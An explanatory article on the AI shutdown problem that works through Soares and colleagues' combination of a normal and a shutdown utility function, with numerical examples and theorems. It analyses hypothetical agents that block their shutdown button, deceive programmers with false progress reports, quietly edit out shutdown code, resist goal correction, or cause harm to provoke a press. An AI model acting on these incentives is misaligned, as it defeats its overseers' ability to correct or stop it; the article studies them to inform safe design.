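# Combining a normal utility function with a shutdown utility function

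## The shutdown button and the two goals

The shutdown problem is how to design an artificial agent that stops when its operators press a button, leaves control of the button to them, and does useful work the rest of the time. Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong gave the problem the form researchers still discuss in *Corrigibility* (2015). They call an agent *corrigible* if it tolerates or assists its makers' attempts to correct it or shut it down. They tried giving one agent two goals, one for its ordinary work and one for shutting down, where the button determines which goal applies. None of the ways they examined of combining the two goals met all their requirements.

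Most machines do not pose a shutdown problem. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind that does not know people could shut it down and cannot stop them. The problem arises when an agent knows about its off switch and can get around it, for example by disabling the switch, talking the operators out of using it, or writing a second program that has no switch. An agent might do these things because of how it chooses between actions.

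### Utility and expected utility

A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. An agent can seldom be sure which outcome an action will bring. Expected utility theory tells it to multiply the utility of each outcome by the probability of that outcome given the action, to add up the products, and to take the action with the highest total:

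EU(action) = sum over outcomes of P(outcome, given the action) × U(outcome)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the rule with an umbrella. The chance of rain is 0.6. Carrying the umbrella keeps the walker dry but encumbered, which is worth 5 in any weather. Leaving it at home is worth 10 if the day stays dry and 0 if it rains, so its expected utility is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, and the walker should take the umbrella. If the utilities are instead 4 for encumbered, 8 for dry and free, and 2 for wet, the outcomes keep the same order, but leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, against 4 for taking it, so the walker should leave it at home. A utility function therefore carries more information than a ranking, because the sizes of the gaps between utilities also affect the choice.

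Utility measures an agent's preferences and is not a separate goal that the agent pursues. An agent whose utility function counts paperclips pursues paperclips. The LessWrong entry *utility function* makes the same point with chocolate ice cream. Words like "wants" and "knows" are also shorthand. Thornley allows readers who dislike them to substitute "acts like it wants", and the argument does not require the agent to have an inner life.

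### Why an ordinary goal gives a reason to avoid shutdown

Suppose an agent's only goal is to make paperclips. It will make 100 today if it keeps running, and none if someone cuts its power first. It thinks the probability of a power cut is 0.3, so if it leaves the switch alone, it expects to make 0.7 × 100 = 70 paperclips. If it could disconnect the switch in the time it takes to make 5 paperclips, it would make 95 for certain. Disconnecting the switch therefore serves its goal better, and would do so as long as the time spent meant losing fewer than 30 paperclips.

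The goal does not mention survival. *The Off-Switch Game*, a study of a robot that can disable its own off switch, gives the same explanation for self-preservation. A rational agent needs no built-in survival instinct, because it cannot achieve its objective once it is dead. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had made the argument about chess, and in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) he reports that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble explaining it to friends. Thornley quotes Stuart Russell's version: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

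Soares and colleagues write that this applies to almost any utility function, and a mathematical result supports claims of this kind. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), by Alexander Turner and colleagues, studies Markov decision processes, the standard setting of reinforcement learning, in which an agent moves from state to state and collects a reward in each. These models often represent shutdown as a state that leads only back to itself. Entering it closes off every other state, so, as *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) explains, shutting down is the best move only under a very particular reward function. In this sense, "most" reward functions count against it. The result concerns optimal policies, meaning agents that always find the best course of action. Turner and colleagues caution that trained systems are rarely optimal and that their theorems do not prove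 that a real superintelligent agent would seek power.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, raises a more recent objection. He grants that staying on helps with a wide range of goals taken singly, but an agent may have many goals at once, possibly including respect for what people want. Whether self-preservation serves the whole set depends on which goals are in it and how much weight each has, and Thorstad finds that the usual argument does not address either. (He points to Gallow, Sharadin, and Southan and colleagues for further criticism.) For example, if the paperclip agent also counted defying its operators as a loss of 40 paperclips, disconnecting the switch would be worth 95 − 40 = 55, less than the 70 it gets by leaving the switch alone. If it counted the loss as 20, disconnecting the switch would be worth 75, and it would do so.

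The objection is sound against the prediction that every capable agent will resist shutdown, but it is weaker against the design problem. Soares and colleagues assume that the programmers may have written the goal wrongly, in which case the programmers also can't be sure that the goal gives obedience the right weight.

### Why a shutdown routine in the code is not enough

A few lines of code that halt the agent whenever someone presses the button would leave its goal unchanged, and they work as long as the agent cannot edit them. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an entry in an online encyclopedia with much material on AI alignment, describes an agent that can. The agent's program searches for the actions that lead to the most paperclips. If the agent understands its own code, it can work out that the shutdown routine will someday cut production short. Editing the code is one of its available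 actions, and removing the routine leads to more paperclips, so the search selects that edit. The entry adds that the agent might also try to hide the change.

Arbital calls code *reflectively consistent* if it would survive such an examination. Code that serves the goal it represents qualifies, because the agent has no reason to rewrite it. A halting routine attached to a paperclip goal does not qualify, because the agent judges the routine only by its effect on paperclip production and so sees it as a defect.

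Guarding the code more closely does not change that standard. In *AGI-08 Talk*, given in 2008, Omohundro (2009) considered putting an operating-system barrier around the program, or engineering into it a kind of revulsion at self-modification. He argued that an intelligent system would treat either as a problem to solve, perhaps by building a proxy to run the forbidden computation or by adding an interpreted layer that it could edit freely without changing its source code. He also argued that agents will protect their utility functions, because a future self with a different function would work for something else. He allowed three odd exceptions, including an agent that adopts and displays a taste for retaliation to deter an enemy.

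Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, formalized this argument and found that it holds for only one way of valuing the future. In their model, the agent chooses at each step both an action and the utility function it will have at the next step. (In a parallel version, it chooses its next policy, the rule by which it acts.) If the agent scores each future moment by the function it will have then, it does best to install one that gives everything the maximum score. Their example is a chess program that discovers a bug in its text interface and sets its utility permanently to 1. If the agent judges the future by its present function but overlooks how an edit would change its later behaviour, it is indifferent between editing and not editing, and may make a harmful edit by accident. Only an agent that foresees the effects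 of an edit and judges them by its present function behaves as Omohundro described. Everitt and colleagues proved that if such an agent starts out acting optimally, every later version of it will still act optimally by the original function.

They count this as good news, except that the agent will resist if its designers got the original function wrong and want to change it. This resistance is an inference, not part of the theorem, because their model lets only the agent rewrite itself. Soares and colleagues argue informally for the same conclusion, and add that it does not help if the agent learns what its programmers really meant. The agent still rates a switch to the intended goal poorly by its current goal, which gives it an incentive to deceive the programmers.

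One could also keep the ordinary goal and add penalties for deceiving the programmers, blocking the button, or building a successor without one. Soares and colleagues think this is generally unsatisfactory, because an agent that still gains by misleading people, and loses points only for what the penalty term defines as deception, has a reason to look for ways of misleading them that the definition doesn't cover. They argue that even if the search never finds anything, nobody should build a system that runs a search which would harm its makers if it succeeded. They compare the problem to a toaster that burns the bread, which an engineer should not fix by adding a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil.

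The remaining option is to change the agent's goal so that, once the button is pressed, shutting down is the best action by the agent's own standard. This is the purpose of the second utility function. Arbital describes a "normal" function for worlds in which the button has not been pressed and a "suspend" function for worlds in which it has, where suspending means ending current tasks with as little further impact as possible and then becoming inactive. An agent with such a goal would write its own shutdown routine if it found the routine missing. Goal preservation, which has caused the trouble so far, would then help the programmers, provided that the combined function actually assigns lower utility to losing the routine.

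### The three-step model

Soares and colleagues reduce the situation to three moments.

1. The agent takes a first action, a1, from a finite set of options.
2. The programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent makes an observation, o, that tells it which.
3. The agent takes a final action, a2, from a second finite set. Some of these final actions amount to shutting down.

For each first action a1, the agent assigns each observation o a probability, written p(o; a1). This is how the model represents manipulation, since the agent's first action can make a button press more or less likely. A press only gives the agent information, and the agent still chooses how to respond, whereas the switch in the paperclip example above cut the current.

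It makes both choices by maximising one function, U(a1, o, a2), and it has to work backwards. At the last step nothing is uncertain any more, so for each combination of first action and observation it picks the final action with the highest utility:

A2(a1, o) = the a2 that maximises U(a1, o, a2)

It can work out these responses in advance. At the first step it therefore weighs each observation by its probability, assumes its own best response to it, and picks the first action with the highest expected utility:

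A1 = the a1 that maximises the sum over o of p(o; a1) × U(a1, o, A2(a1, o))

This is the same calculation as in the umbrella example, with observations in place of the weather. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility*, an online explainer that retells the paper's results as a series of casino gambles, stresses that the results follow straightforwardly from maximising an expected value and don't depend on anything specific to shutdown.

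The model has three utility functions. The *normal utility function*, U_N, is what Soares and colleagues call the programmers' "first stab at specifying their own goals". They treat it as untrusted, since it may be flawed and the button is there in case it is. The *shutdown utility function*, U_S, scores outcomes by how well the agent shuts down. In the simplest version, the score depends only on the agent's final action after the button is pressed. It is the *shutdown payoff*, c_high, if that action is a shutdown, and a lower number, c_low, otherwise. In richer versions, the score can also depend on the first action, for instance by being lower if the agent built a successor that nobody can turn off. The *combined utility function*, U, is the one the agent maximises, and the design question is how to build it from the other two.

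Neither U_N nor U_S is enough on its own. A paperclip agent with only U_N chooses between good wire, which yields 100 paperclips if it then runs its machines, and cheap wire, which yields 80. It then either runs the machines or halts, and halting yields nothing. Running is therefore better whichever wire it bought and whether or not anybody has pressed the button. The agent values good wire at 100 and cheap wire at 80, however likely a press is, so it buys the good wire and keeps working even if the programmers press the button. It leaves the button alone only because a press wouldn't change what it does. An agent with only U_S, set at 1 for halting and 0 for anything else, would halt after a press but would have no reason to make paperclips. Some rule has to combine the two functions. The most natural rule uses U_N when nobody has pressed the button and U_S when somebody has, but it gives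 the agent an incentive to influence whether the button is pressed. In 2010, Armstrong had already proposed a way to remove that incentive.

### Five requirements

Soares and colleagues do not claim to know exactly what corrigible behaviour is. They do list five things that U must achieve at the least, which they call desiderata. In plain words:

1. **Shut down when pressed.** After a press, shutting down must be the agent's best choice.
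2. **Do not prevent a press.** U must give the agent no incentive to stop the programmers from pressing the button, whether by force or by persuasion.
3. **Do not cause a press.** U must give it no incentive to press the button itself or to get somebody else to press it.
4. **Build only successors that also obey.** Whatever new agents or subsystems it creates must respond to shutdown commands as well.
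5. **Otherwise maximise U_N.** In every other respect the agent should do its ordinary work as well as it can.

Without the fifth, the problem would be trivial, because an agent that always shuts down immediately would satisfy the others. Thornley's practical reason for including it is that if the only agents that shut down reliably are useless, developers may choose to build useful agents that do not shut down reliably.

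Later work still uses this list of requirements. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) presents a method for making goals accept updates and measures it against the list, claiming to meet the first three requirements and the fifth, and the fourth with an extension. Thornley combines the second and third requirements and leaves out the one about successors. Thorstad drops the third because he sees nothing wrong with an agent that encourages its own shutdown when its actions would otherwise end in catastrophe. Soares and colleagues are concerned about an agent that behaves badly on purpose so that the programmers will press the button. The third requirement rules out both, and a designer who wanted to allow the first kind of agent would need a way to tell it from the second.

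The word "otherwise" is also imprecise. Keeping a successor obedient takes time and computing power that an agent could have used to pursue U_N, and Soares and colleagues leave open how much of either it should devote to the task. They note that an agent told to preserve its shutdown behaviour no matter what might use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. The five requirements are also narrower than corrigibility in general, which they take to include not deceiving the programmers about anything and repairing broken safety measures, or at least reporting the damage.

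### What the model leaves out

Soares and colleagues call their constructions toy models and do not expect to fit real agents with literal shutdown buttons. They chose shutdown because it is a crude form of correction that is simple enough to specify fully. They think the eventual theory of corrigible reasoning will probably look nothing like a combination of two utility functions. Unlike the agent in the model, a real agent acts many times and cannot search every option for the best one. The model also leaves out how the agent forms its probabilities.

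The largest simplification is the assumption that the programmers already have a satisfactory U_S, which the paper calls unrealistic in a footnote. A program on a single computer that has had little contact with the outside world might only need to save its state to disk and turn off the power. But suppose the agent is halfway through putting up a building when someone presses the button. If it drops control of the heavy machinery at once, it may endanger people nearby. If it has to take down what it has built, parts of the agent must stay active for hours or days. If it is told to dispose of dangerous materials first, a capable agent could follow the order literally in ways nobody intended.

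Arbital calls the problem of moving an agent from one utility function to another without making it care about the switch the *switch problem*. This problem remains even if we assume a good U_S. Separating it from the problem of defining shutdown makes failures easier to diagnose, because if a combination fails even with a perfect U_S, the definition of shutdown cannot be the cause. If a combination worked, we would still need to define shutdown.

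A satisfactory U_S has no fixed scale, and neither does U_N. Multiplying every utility in a function by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to all of them, leaves the agent's preferences unchanged. In the first umbrella case, multiplying by 10 and adding 7 turns the totals of 5 and 4 into 57 and 47, and the walker still takes the umbrella. The second set of utilities changed the walker's choice because it altered the gaps between outcomes in different proportions, which this kind of rescaling cannot do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rivals to expected utility gives the underlying theorem, which is that if an agent's preferences over gambles satisfy certain axioms, they determine its utility function only up to such changes.

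For U_S, this means that a payoff of 1 for shutting down and 0 for anything else describes the same preferences as 1,000 and 0, or −5 and −6. An agent with U_S alone would halt after a press in all three cases, and the idea of a safe shutdown gives no reason to choose one pair of numbers over another. U_N can be rescaled and shifted in the same way when it is used alone. A combined U, however, puts the 100 for a day's paperclips and the 1 for shutting down into the same expectation, where, as Soares and colleagues point out, the value of c_high matters.

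## Why switching goals makes the agent care about the button

The most natural way to combine the two functions, the *switch combination*, lets the button choose between them:

U(a1, o, a2) = U_N(a1, o, a2) if o shows no press

U(a1, o, a2) = U_S(a1, o, a2) if o shows a press

Soares and colleagues introduce this way of switching goals as the straightforward option, and Arbital calls it "naive compounding". It meets the requirement that the agent shut down after a press, because only U_S counts from then on. The agent halts even if it is one step away from finishing its paperclips. The problem arises earlier, when the agent is choosing its first action and the button may or may not be pressed.

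### What a first action is worth

The agent works backwards from its final action. If nobody presses the button, it will take whichever final action does best by U_N. The *normal-goal value* of a first action, written v_N(a1), is the utility it then gets: what the first action is worth under U_N, given that there is no press. In the earlier wire example, v_N was 100 for good wire and 80 for cheap wire. If somebody does press the button, the agent will shut down and receive the shutdown payoff, c_high, whatever its first action was. Weighing the two cases by their probabilities gives the value of a first action:

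EU(a1) = P(not pressed; a1) × v_N(a1) + P(pressed; a1) × c_high

The lower payoff, c_low, does not affect the agent's first action, because the agent never expects to receive it. Cutting c_low from 0 to −1,000 to stress how bad it is to disobey would leave that action unchanged.

The remaining expression is a weighted average of v_N and c_high, and the agent can change the weights. It can raise the average by raising v_N, which means doing the ordinary work better, as the programmers want. It can also raise the average by shifting probability towards whichever of v_N and c_high is larger. The walker deciding about an umbrella could not shift the probabilities, because carrying an umbrella has no effect on the rain. But the agent's first action, a1, can affect the button, so a1 appears in the probabilities as well as in v_N.

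The switch combination would work if no available action affected the button. Suppose the probability of a press were 0.4 whatever the agent did. Every total would then contain the same term, 0.4 × c_high, so the agent would pick the action with the highest v_N. The size of c_high would not affect the choice, just as it does not in U_S alone. But if one action leads to a press with probability 0.1 and another with probability 0.9, c_high adds much more to one total than to the other, so its size can affect which action the agent picks.

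### An example with three actions

Suppose the agent can choose among three first actions. The *default action* serves U_N best and does not tamper with the button. The *blocking action* gives up some value under U_N to make a press less likely, and the *pressing action* gives up some to make a press more likely. The numbers below are invented for illustration, but the formula is from Soares and colleagues.

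| First action | v_N | Probability of a press | Expected utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Default | 10 | 0.4 | 6 + 0.4 × c_high |
| Blocking | 9 | 0.1 | 8.1 + 0.1 × c_high |
| Pressing | 9 | 0.9 | 0.9 + 0.9 × c_high |

By U_N alone, the default action is the best of the three. Under the combined function, the choice depends on c_high:

| c_high | Default | Blocking | Pressing | What the agent does |
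| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −5 | 4 | 7.6 | −3.6 | Blocks |
| 1 | 6.4 | 8.2 | 1.8 | Blocks |
| 7 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 7.2 | Default and blocking tie |
| 8 | 9.2 | 8.9 | 8.1 | Leaves the button alone |
| 10.2 | 10.08 | 9.12 | 10.08 | Default and pressing tie |
| 12 | 10.8 | 9.3 | 11.7 | Presses |
| 1,000 | 406 | 108.1 | 900.9 | Presses |

The agent blocks the button if c_high is below 7, causes it to be pressed if c_high is above 10.2, and leaves it alone in between.

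Counting outcomes over 100 runs shows where the 7 comes from. The default action leads to a press in 40 runs and the blocking action in 10. In the 60 runs where nobody would have pressed the button anyway, the agent loses 1 by blocking, for a total of 60. In the 30 runs where blocking prevents a press, the agent gets 9 instead of c_high. Blocking is better than the default if 30 × (9 − c_high) is more than 60, which means c_high must be below 7. The pressing action changes 50 runs from no press to a press, and in each of these the agent gets c_high instead of 10. The agent loses 1 only in the 10 runs that remain without a press. Pressing is better than the default if 50 × (c_high − 10) is more than 10, which means c_high must be above 10.2.

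The payoffs of −5, 1 and 1,000 were interchangeable in U_S alone, but in the combined function −5 and 1 make the agent block the button, and 1,000 makes it seek a press. Rescaling U_N alone can cause the same problems. If the programmers multiplied U_N by 10 and left c_high at 8, the default action would be worth 60 + 3.2 = 63.2 and the blocking action 81 + 0.8 = 81.8, so an agent that had left the button alone would now block it. Only a change applied to both functions at once is harmless. If we multiply both by 10 and add 7, the safe range moves to between 77 and 109.

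### The two theorems

Soares and colleagues prove that this does not depend on a particular choice of numbers. Their Theorem 1 covers any blocking action, meaning one with a lower v_N and a lower probability of a press than the default action. For each such action, there is a number ζ (zeta) such that, if c_high is below ζ, the combined function gives the blocking action a higher expected utility than the default.

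The proof compares the two totals. Write χ (chi) for the cost of blocking, which is the difference in v_N between the default and the blocking action. Write δ (delta) for the amount by which blocking raises the probability of no press. In the example χ is 10 − 9 = 1 and δ is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. Because shutting down is always possible and pays more than anything else after a press, the agent can count on c_high in the pressed case. The expected utilities are therefore:

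EU(default) = P(not pressed; default) × v_N(default) + P(pressed; default) × c_high

EU(blocking) = P(not pressed; blocking) × (v_N(default) − χ) + P(pressed; blocking) × c_high

Subtracting the first line from the second and collecting terms leaves:

EU(blocking) − EU(default) = δ × (v_N(blocking) − c_high) − P(not pressed; default) × χ

The term with δ is the gain in the runs where blocking averts a press, and the term with χ is the loss in the runs where there would have been no press anyway. As c_high falls, the gain grows without limit while the loss stays the same, so at some point blocking must come out ahead. Setting the difference to zero gives that point:

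ζ = v_N(blocking) − P(not pressed; default) × χ / δ

With the numbers from the example, ζ = 9 − 0.6 × 1 / 0.3 = 9 − 2 = 7, which matches the table.

Theorem 2 is the counterpart for pressing. For any action that has a lower v_N than the default and a higher probability of a press, there is a threshold for c_high above which the action scores higher than the default under the combined function. Soares and colleagues leave out the proof because it is symmetric. The same steps give a threshold of v_N(pressing) + P(not pressed; default) × χ / δ, where δ is now the amount by which the action raises the probability of a press. In the example, this is 9 + 0.6 × 1 / 0.5 = 10.2.

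One of the casino gambles in *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* has the same structure as blocking. A coin flip pays $100 or $10 and is worth $55 on average. The casino offers to replace it with a 75% chance of $90 and a 25% chance of $10, which is worth $70. A gambler who cares only about the average should accept, giving up part of the larger prize for a better chance of winning it. Pressing works the other way round. The larger prize is then c_high, and the agent gives up part of the smaller one, v_N, for a better chance of c_high. (Readers who compare the guide with the paper should know that it pairs its two claims with the wrong theorems. Its Claim 1 corresponds to Theorem 2, and its Claim 2 to Theorem 1.)

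The theorems compare a tampering action with the default and do not predict that the agent will take it, since some third action may be better still. Nor do they put ζ at any particular height. If blocking lowered the probability of a press only from 0.4 to 0.35, again at a cost of 1, ζ would be 9 − 0.6 / 0.05 = −3, and an agent with a c_high of 0 would not bother. Whether a given payoff is safe therefore depends on which actions the agent can find, and its designers may not know this when they choose the payoff. (Thornley's later theorems reach a similar two-sided conclusion from more general assumptions about preferences.)

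### Cheaper tampering leaves a narrower safe range

A payoff of 8 is safe against the blocking action in the table. But suppose the agent finds a cheaper way to bring the probability of a press down to 0.1, one that costs 0.5 instead of 1. The threshold rises to 9.5 − 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.3 = 8.5, and an agent with a payoff of 8 now blocks the button. If we keep the probabilities from the example and let the cost of both kinds of tampering fall, the safe range shrinks:

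| Cost of tampering | Agent blocks if c_high is below | Agent presses if c_high is above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7 | 10.2 |
| 0.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 |
| 0.1 | 9.7 | 10.02 |
| 0.01 | 9.97 | 10.002 |

For a cost χ, the range runs from 10 − 3χ to 10 + 0.2χ. As χ shrinks, both ends approach 10, the v_N of the default action. Soares and colleagues make the same point in a footnote. If the cost of manipulation is high, a c_high near the value of the best normal outcome may be enough, but c_high has to move closer to that value as the cost falls. They then consider setting c_high equal to that value from the start.

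This makes a workable payoff hard to find by trial and error. A weak agent may have no easy way to influence its operators, so many payoffs look safe in testing. MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, the text of a talk Soares gave at Google, warns that a more capable system is more likely to find creative ways around a shutdown, such as tricking the programmers into thinking it is safer than it is. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares, Fallenstein and Yudkowsky worked when they wrote *Corrigibility*.) If greater capability also makes tampering easier, the range of safe payoffs narrows as the agent improves, even though its utility function stays the same.

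The range is also lopsided. At a cost of 1, it extends 3 below the best normal outcome and only 0.2 above it, because the cost is subtracted from U_N, which counts only if there is no press. The cost therefore counts in 90 runs out of 100 after the blocking action, but in only 10 out of 100 after the pressing action.

The same asymmetry weakens any penalty for tampering that the programmers write into U_N. Suppose they subtract 3 from U_N whenever the agent tampers in either direction, which raises the total loss from tampering from 1 to 4. The safe range then runs from −2 to 10.8, so the lower limit has moved by 9 and the upper limit by only 0.6. The penalty doesn't remove the lower limit either. Soares and colleagues note that an agent with a low enough c_high could have reason to resist the programmers even though U_N penalises resistance.

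### Why equal scores do not balance

Giving both jobs the same score isn't necessarily enough to keep the agent from caring about the button. MIRI's *AI Alignment*, the transcript of a talk Yudkowsky gave at Stanford in 2016, uses this scoring for a robot that has to fill a cauldron. If the button is off, the robot gets 1 for a full cauldron and 0 for an empty one. If the button is on, it gets 1 for suspending itself safely and 0 otherwise.

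Success is worth the same in both cases, but the robot probably expects different scores from them, because many things can go wrong when filling a cauldron and suspending itself is easy. If the robot is 95% sure of filling the cauldron and certain that it can suspend itself, the unpressed case has an expected score of 0.95 and the pressed case 1. It then has a reason to press the button or, as Yudkowsky puts it, to "troll the programmers into shutting me down". If it saw only a 90% chance of suspending itself successfully, the pressed case would have an expected score of 0.9, and the robot would have a reason to keep people away from the button. Soares judges in *Fundamental Difficulties in Aligning Advanced AI* that the imbalance probably favours pressing in this example.

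To balance the expectations, the programmers would have to know how well the agent can do under each function. According to Arbital, naive compounding fails because they cannot foresee the best policies the agent will find, and so cannot scale the two functions to make those policies equally attractive. The scaling is hardest in the cases that matter most, because an agent good enough to be worth building will often find policies its programmers did not think of.

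Events outside the agent's control can also upset the balance. Arbital gives the example of an asteroid with a 99% chance of hitting Earth. A strike is terrible under U_N, which gives weight to human lives, but not nearly as bad under U_S, which is about shutting down. An agent with the switch combination therefore has a reason to get the button pressed. Pressing it changes which function scores the disaster but does nothing to divert the asteroid, and if the agent could have helped to divert it, shutting down makes matters worse.

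Thorstad would let an agent encourage its own shutdown to avert a catastrophe of its own making, but the switch combination does not single out that case. It gives the agent an incentive to get the button pressed whenever its prospects under U_N (v_N) are poor compared with c_high, even when people need its help. The button was meant for cases where U_N is flawed and gives a high score to something the programmers would find appalling, but v_N is high in those cases, so the agent has a reason to block the button.

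In the switch combination, the agent learns from a press which utility function applies, but it doesn't change its estimate of how good its work would have been, because it has no doubts about its goal. The robot in *The Off-Switch Game*, by contrast, is uncertain what its human wants. As long as the human decides rationally, this uncertainty gives the robot a positive incentive to let her control the off switch, because it can learn about her preferences from her decision.

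### What tampering can look like

Soares and colleagues mention that the agent can block a press by deceiving the programmers so that they see no reason to press the button, or by physically preventing them from reaching it. The agent can also cause a press, either by deceiving the programmers into pressing the button or by physical means. In Arbital's example of the latter, the agent builds a robotic arm to press it.

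The formula depends on the first action only through v_N and the probability of a press, so it gives the same result for a lie, a locked door and an honest reassurance if they reduce v_N by the same amount and have the same effect on that probability. Soares and colleagues therefore warn that the condition in their theorems, a loss of v_N together with a change in the probability of a press, is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation.

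In their example of a harmless action that fits the condition, an agent puts extra effort into making sure a new subagent is corrigible. The effort lowers v_N somewhat, and it may reassure the programmers, making them less likely to press the button. Under the condition, this counts as a blocking action, even though the programmers would have wanted it.

Some manipulative actions do not meet the theorem's condition. Suppose a false progress report takes less time to write than a true one and lowers the probability of a press from 0.4 to 0.1. The time saved raises v_N from 10 to 10.1. Because lying does not reduce utility under U_N, the theorem does not apply, but the agent has an even stronger reason to lie than in the cases the theorem covers. At a c_high of 10, the false report is worth 0.9 × 10.1 + 0.1 × 10 = 10.09, compared with 10 for the true report. Setting c_high near the value of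 the best honest outcome does not remove this incentive, because the lie also yields more utility under U_N.

The imprecision does not matter for showing that a combination fails the requirements, because that takes only one action that is manipulative, has the right form, and scores higher than the default. It would matter if someone used the condition as a safeguard, for example by forbidding every action that gives up some v_N and changes the probability of a press. That rule would forbid the extra work on the subagent but allow the false report.

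The subagent example also shows that the switch combination partly meets the fourth requirement. Suppose a richer U_S gives 8 if everything stops after a press and 0 if a successor keeps running. Suppose also that building an obedient successor lowers v_N from 10 to 9.5, and that the probability of a press is 0.4. The expected utility is 0.6 × 9.5 + 0.4 × 8 = 8.9 with the obedient successor and 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 with the disobedient one, so the agent builds the obedient one. But this choice depends on how likely the agent thinks a press is. If it has already found a way to lower the probability to 0.01, the expected utilities become 9.485 and 9.9, and it has little reason to preserve its shutdown behaviour in what it builds next.

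### Harm done to provoke a press

If c_high is too high and the agent can reach the button, it presses the button, shuts down, and does no work, which is mostly a nuisance. Putting the button where only the programmers can reach it leaves the agent's incentive unchanged and removes the least harmful way of acting on it. The agent then has to get people to press the button, which Arbital describes as more worrying than the agent pressing it with the robotic arm.

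People press a shutdown button when an agent behaves badly, so an agent with a strong enough incentive to be shut down might deliberately cause harm to convince its programmers to press it, as Soares and colleagues point out. A commenter on *Stop button*, a post that proposes a different design based on causal reasoning, describes an agent that works normally until bad luck lowers its estimate of what it can achieve. Shutting down now has higher expected utility than carrying on and takes little effort, so the agent considers "acting real scary-like" until the humans press the button. The commenter offers this as a test for the proposal, and the reply under the post is that the proposed training would not reward such behaviour.

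Harm hardly counts against an action that makes the programmers almost certain to press the button. Suppose c_high is 12 and the agent cannot press the button itself. It could do something so destructive that v_N falls from 10 to −50, after which the programmers would press the button with probability 0.99. This action is worth 0.01 × (−50) + 0.99 × 12 = 11.38, and the default action is worth 10.8. The loss of 60 counts only in the 1% of cases where nobody presses. More alarming behaviour makes a press more likely, so the harm counts even less. If a press were certain, no amount of damage would lower the action's value, and the agent would prefer it to the default at any c_high above 10.

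A penalty for harm in U_N does little here because U_N is switched off in nearly every case where the agent does the harm, so the penalty has to be in U_S. If U_S also subtracted 60 for the destruction, the action would be worth −0.5 + 0.99 × (12 − 60) = −48.02, and the agent would not take it. But U_S would then need an adequate list of the harms an agent might do to get attention, weighted adequately, and the programmers put in the button because they did not trust themselves to write such a list for U_N.

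It is unclear which of the two failures is worse. An agent that blocks its button stays in operation and out of control, and if its goal is flawed, the damage can go on for as long as it runs. An agent that wants a press stops once it has one. But blocking does damage mainly when U_N, or the way the agent pursues it, is flawed. An agent would do harm to provoke a press even if U_N described human interests perfectly, as long as c_high were high enough, because it expects U_S to be the function that counts afterwards.

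The programmers could reduce the danger by pressing the button whenever the agent asked them to. Asking is easier than destroying something, so the agent would ask. The machine would then be safe, but it would request its own shutdown before doing any work, unless something prevented the shutdown until the work was done. *Shutdown seeking AI* (2024) proposes building agents on that principle.

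## Setting the shutdown payoff in advance

In the example with three actions, the safe range always included 10, the most the agent can get under U_N if nobody presses the button. Soares and colleagues turn this into a rule, which is equation 10 of their paper:

c_high = the maximum, over all a1 and a2, of U_N(a1, not pressed, a2)

To apply this rule, the programmers calculate the value under U_N of every pair of first and final actions, assuming no press, and set the shutdown payoff to the largest value. The rule is for the simplest version of the model, in which the agent observes only whether there was a press and every shutdown earns the same payoff.

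### How the rule removes both incentives

With c_high at 10, the default action is worth 6 + 4 = 10, the blocking action 8.1 + 1 = 9.1, and the pressing action 0.9 + 9 = 9.9, so the agent takes the default action and doesn't interfere with the button.

The result does not depend on these numbers. Write M for the maximum. If we put M in place of c_high in the switch formula and rearrange, we get:

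EU(a1) = M − P(not pressed; a1) × (M − v_N(a1))

The last bracket is the amount by which an action falls short of the best one. It can't be negative, so no action is worth more than M. An action that reaches the maximum is worth M whatever the probability of a press, so the agent gains nothing by giving up normal-goal value to change that probability. In the example, the blocking action falls short by 1 in 90 of the 100 runs, which lowers its expected value by 0.9. In the other 10 runs, the pressing action falls short by 1, which lowers its expected value by 0.1.

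The maximum covers every first action, including dishonest ones. The false progress report described earlier had a v_N of 10.1. If that is the highest v_N, the rule sets c_high to 10.1, and the agent still lies. It now lies only to save time, because it no longer cares how the lie affects the button.

The rearranged formula also shows a weakness. A shortfall lowers the agent's utility only in the runs where nobody presses the button. A useless action that has a v_N of 0 and makes a press certain falls short by 10, but the shortfall never counts, so the action is worth 10 and ties with the best work the agent could do. An action with a v_N of −1,000 that made a press certain would tie as well. The rule gives the agent no incentive to prefer or avoid these actions, so what it does depends on how it breaks ties. If the programmers mistakenly set the payoff even slightly too high, at 10.01, the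 useless action is worth 10.01 and the default action 10.004, so the agent gets itself shut down.

### What the programmers would have to know

Soares and colleagues note that when the programmers build the agent, they may not know what it can expect under U_N. The cases below apply the switch formula to invented numbers, and Soares and colleagues do not work through them.

Suppose the programmers set the payoff at 10 and the agent finds a plan worth 12. With the press probabilities of the example, it blocks the button if blocking lowers its payoff by less than about 0.67. If its best plan is worth only 8, it brings about a press unless doing so lowers its payoff by 10 or more. Deterring the agent therefore takes a much larger loss after an overestimate of 2 than after an underestimate of 2, so programmers who were unsure of the maximum might prefer to guess low. But if the guess is too low,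 the agent may block its button and keep running when U_N is flawed.

A different difficulty arises when a project's outcome is uncertain. Suppose the best available project yields 10 or 0 with equal probability, so its expected utility is 5. If the programmers set the payoff to the best outcome, 10, the default action is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7. A pressing action that lowers the project's expected utility to 4 is worth 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.4, so the agent presses. The programmers should instead set the payoff to the highest expected utility, 5, which makes the default action worth 5 and the pressing action worth 4.9. But to find that number, they need the right probabilities for every project as well as the right utilities.

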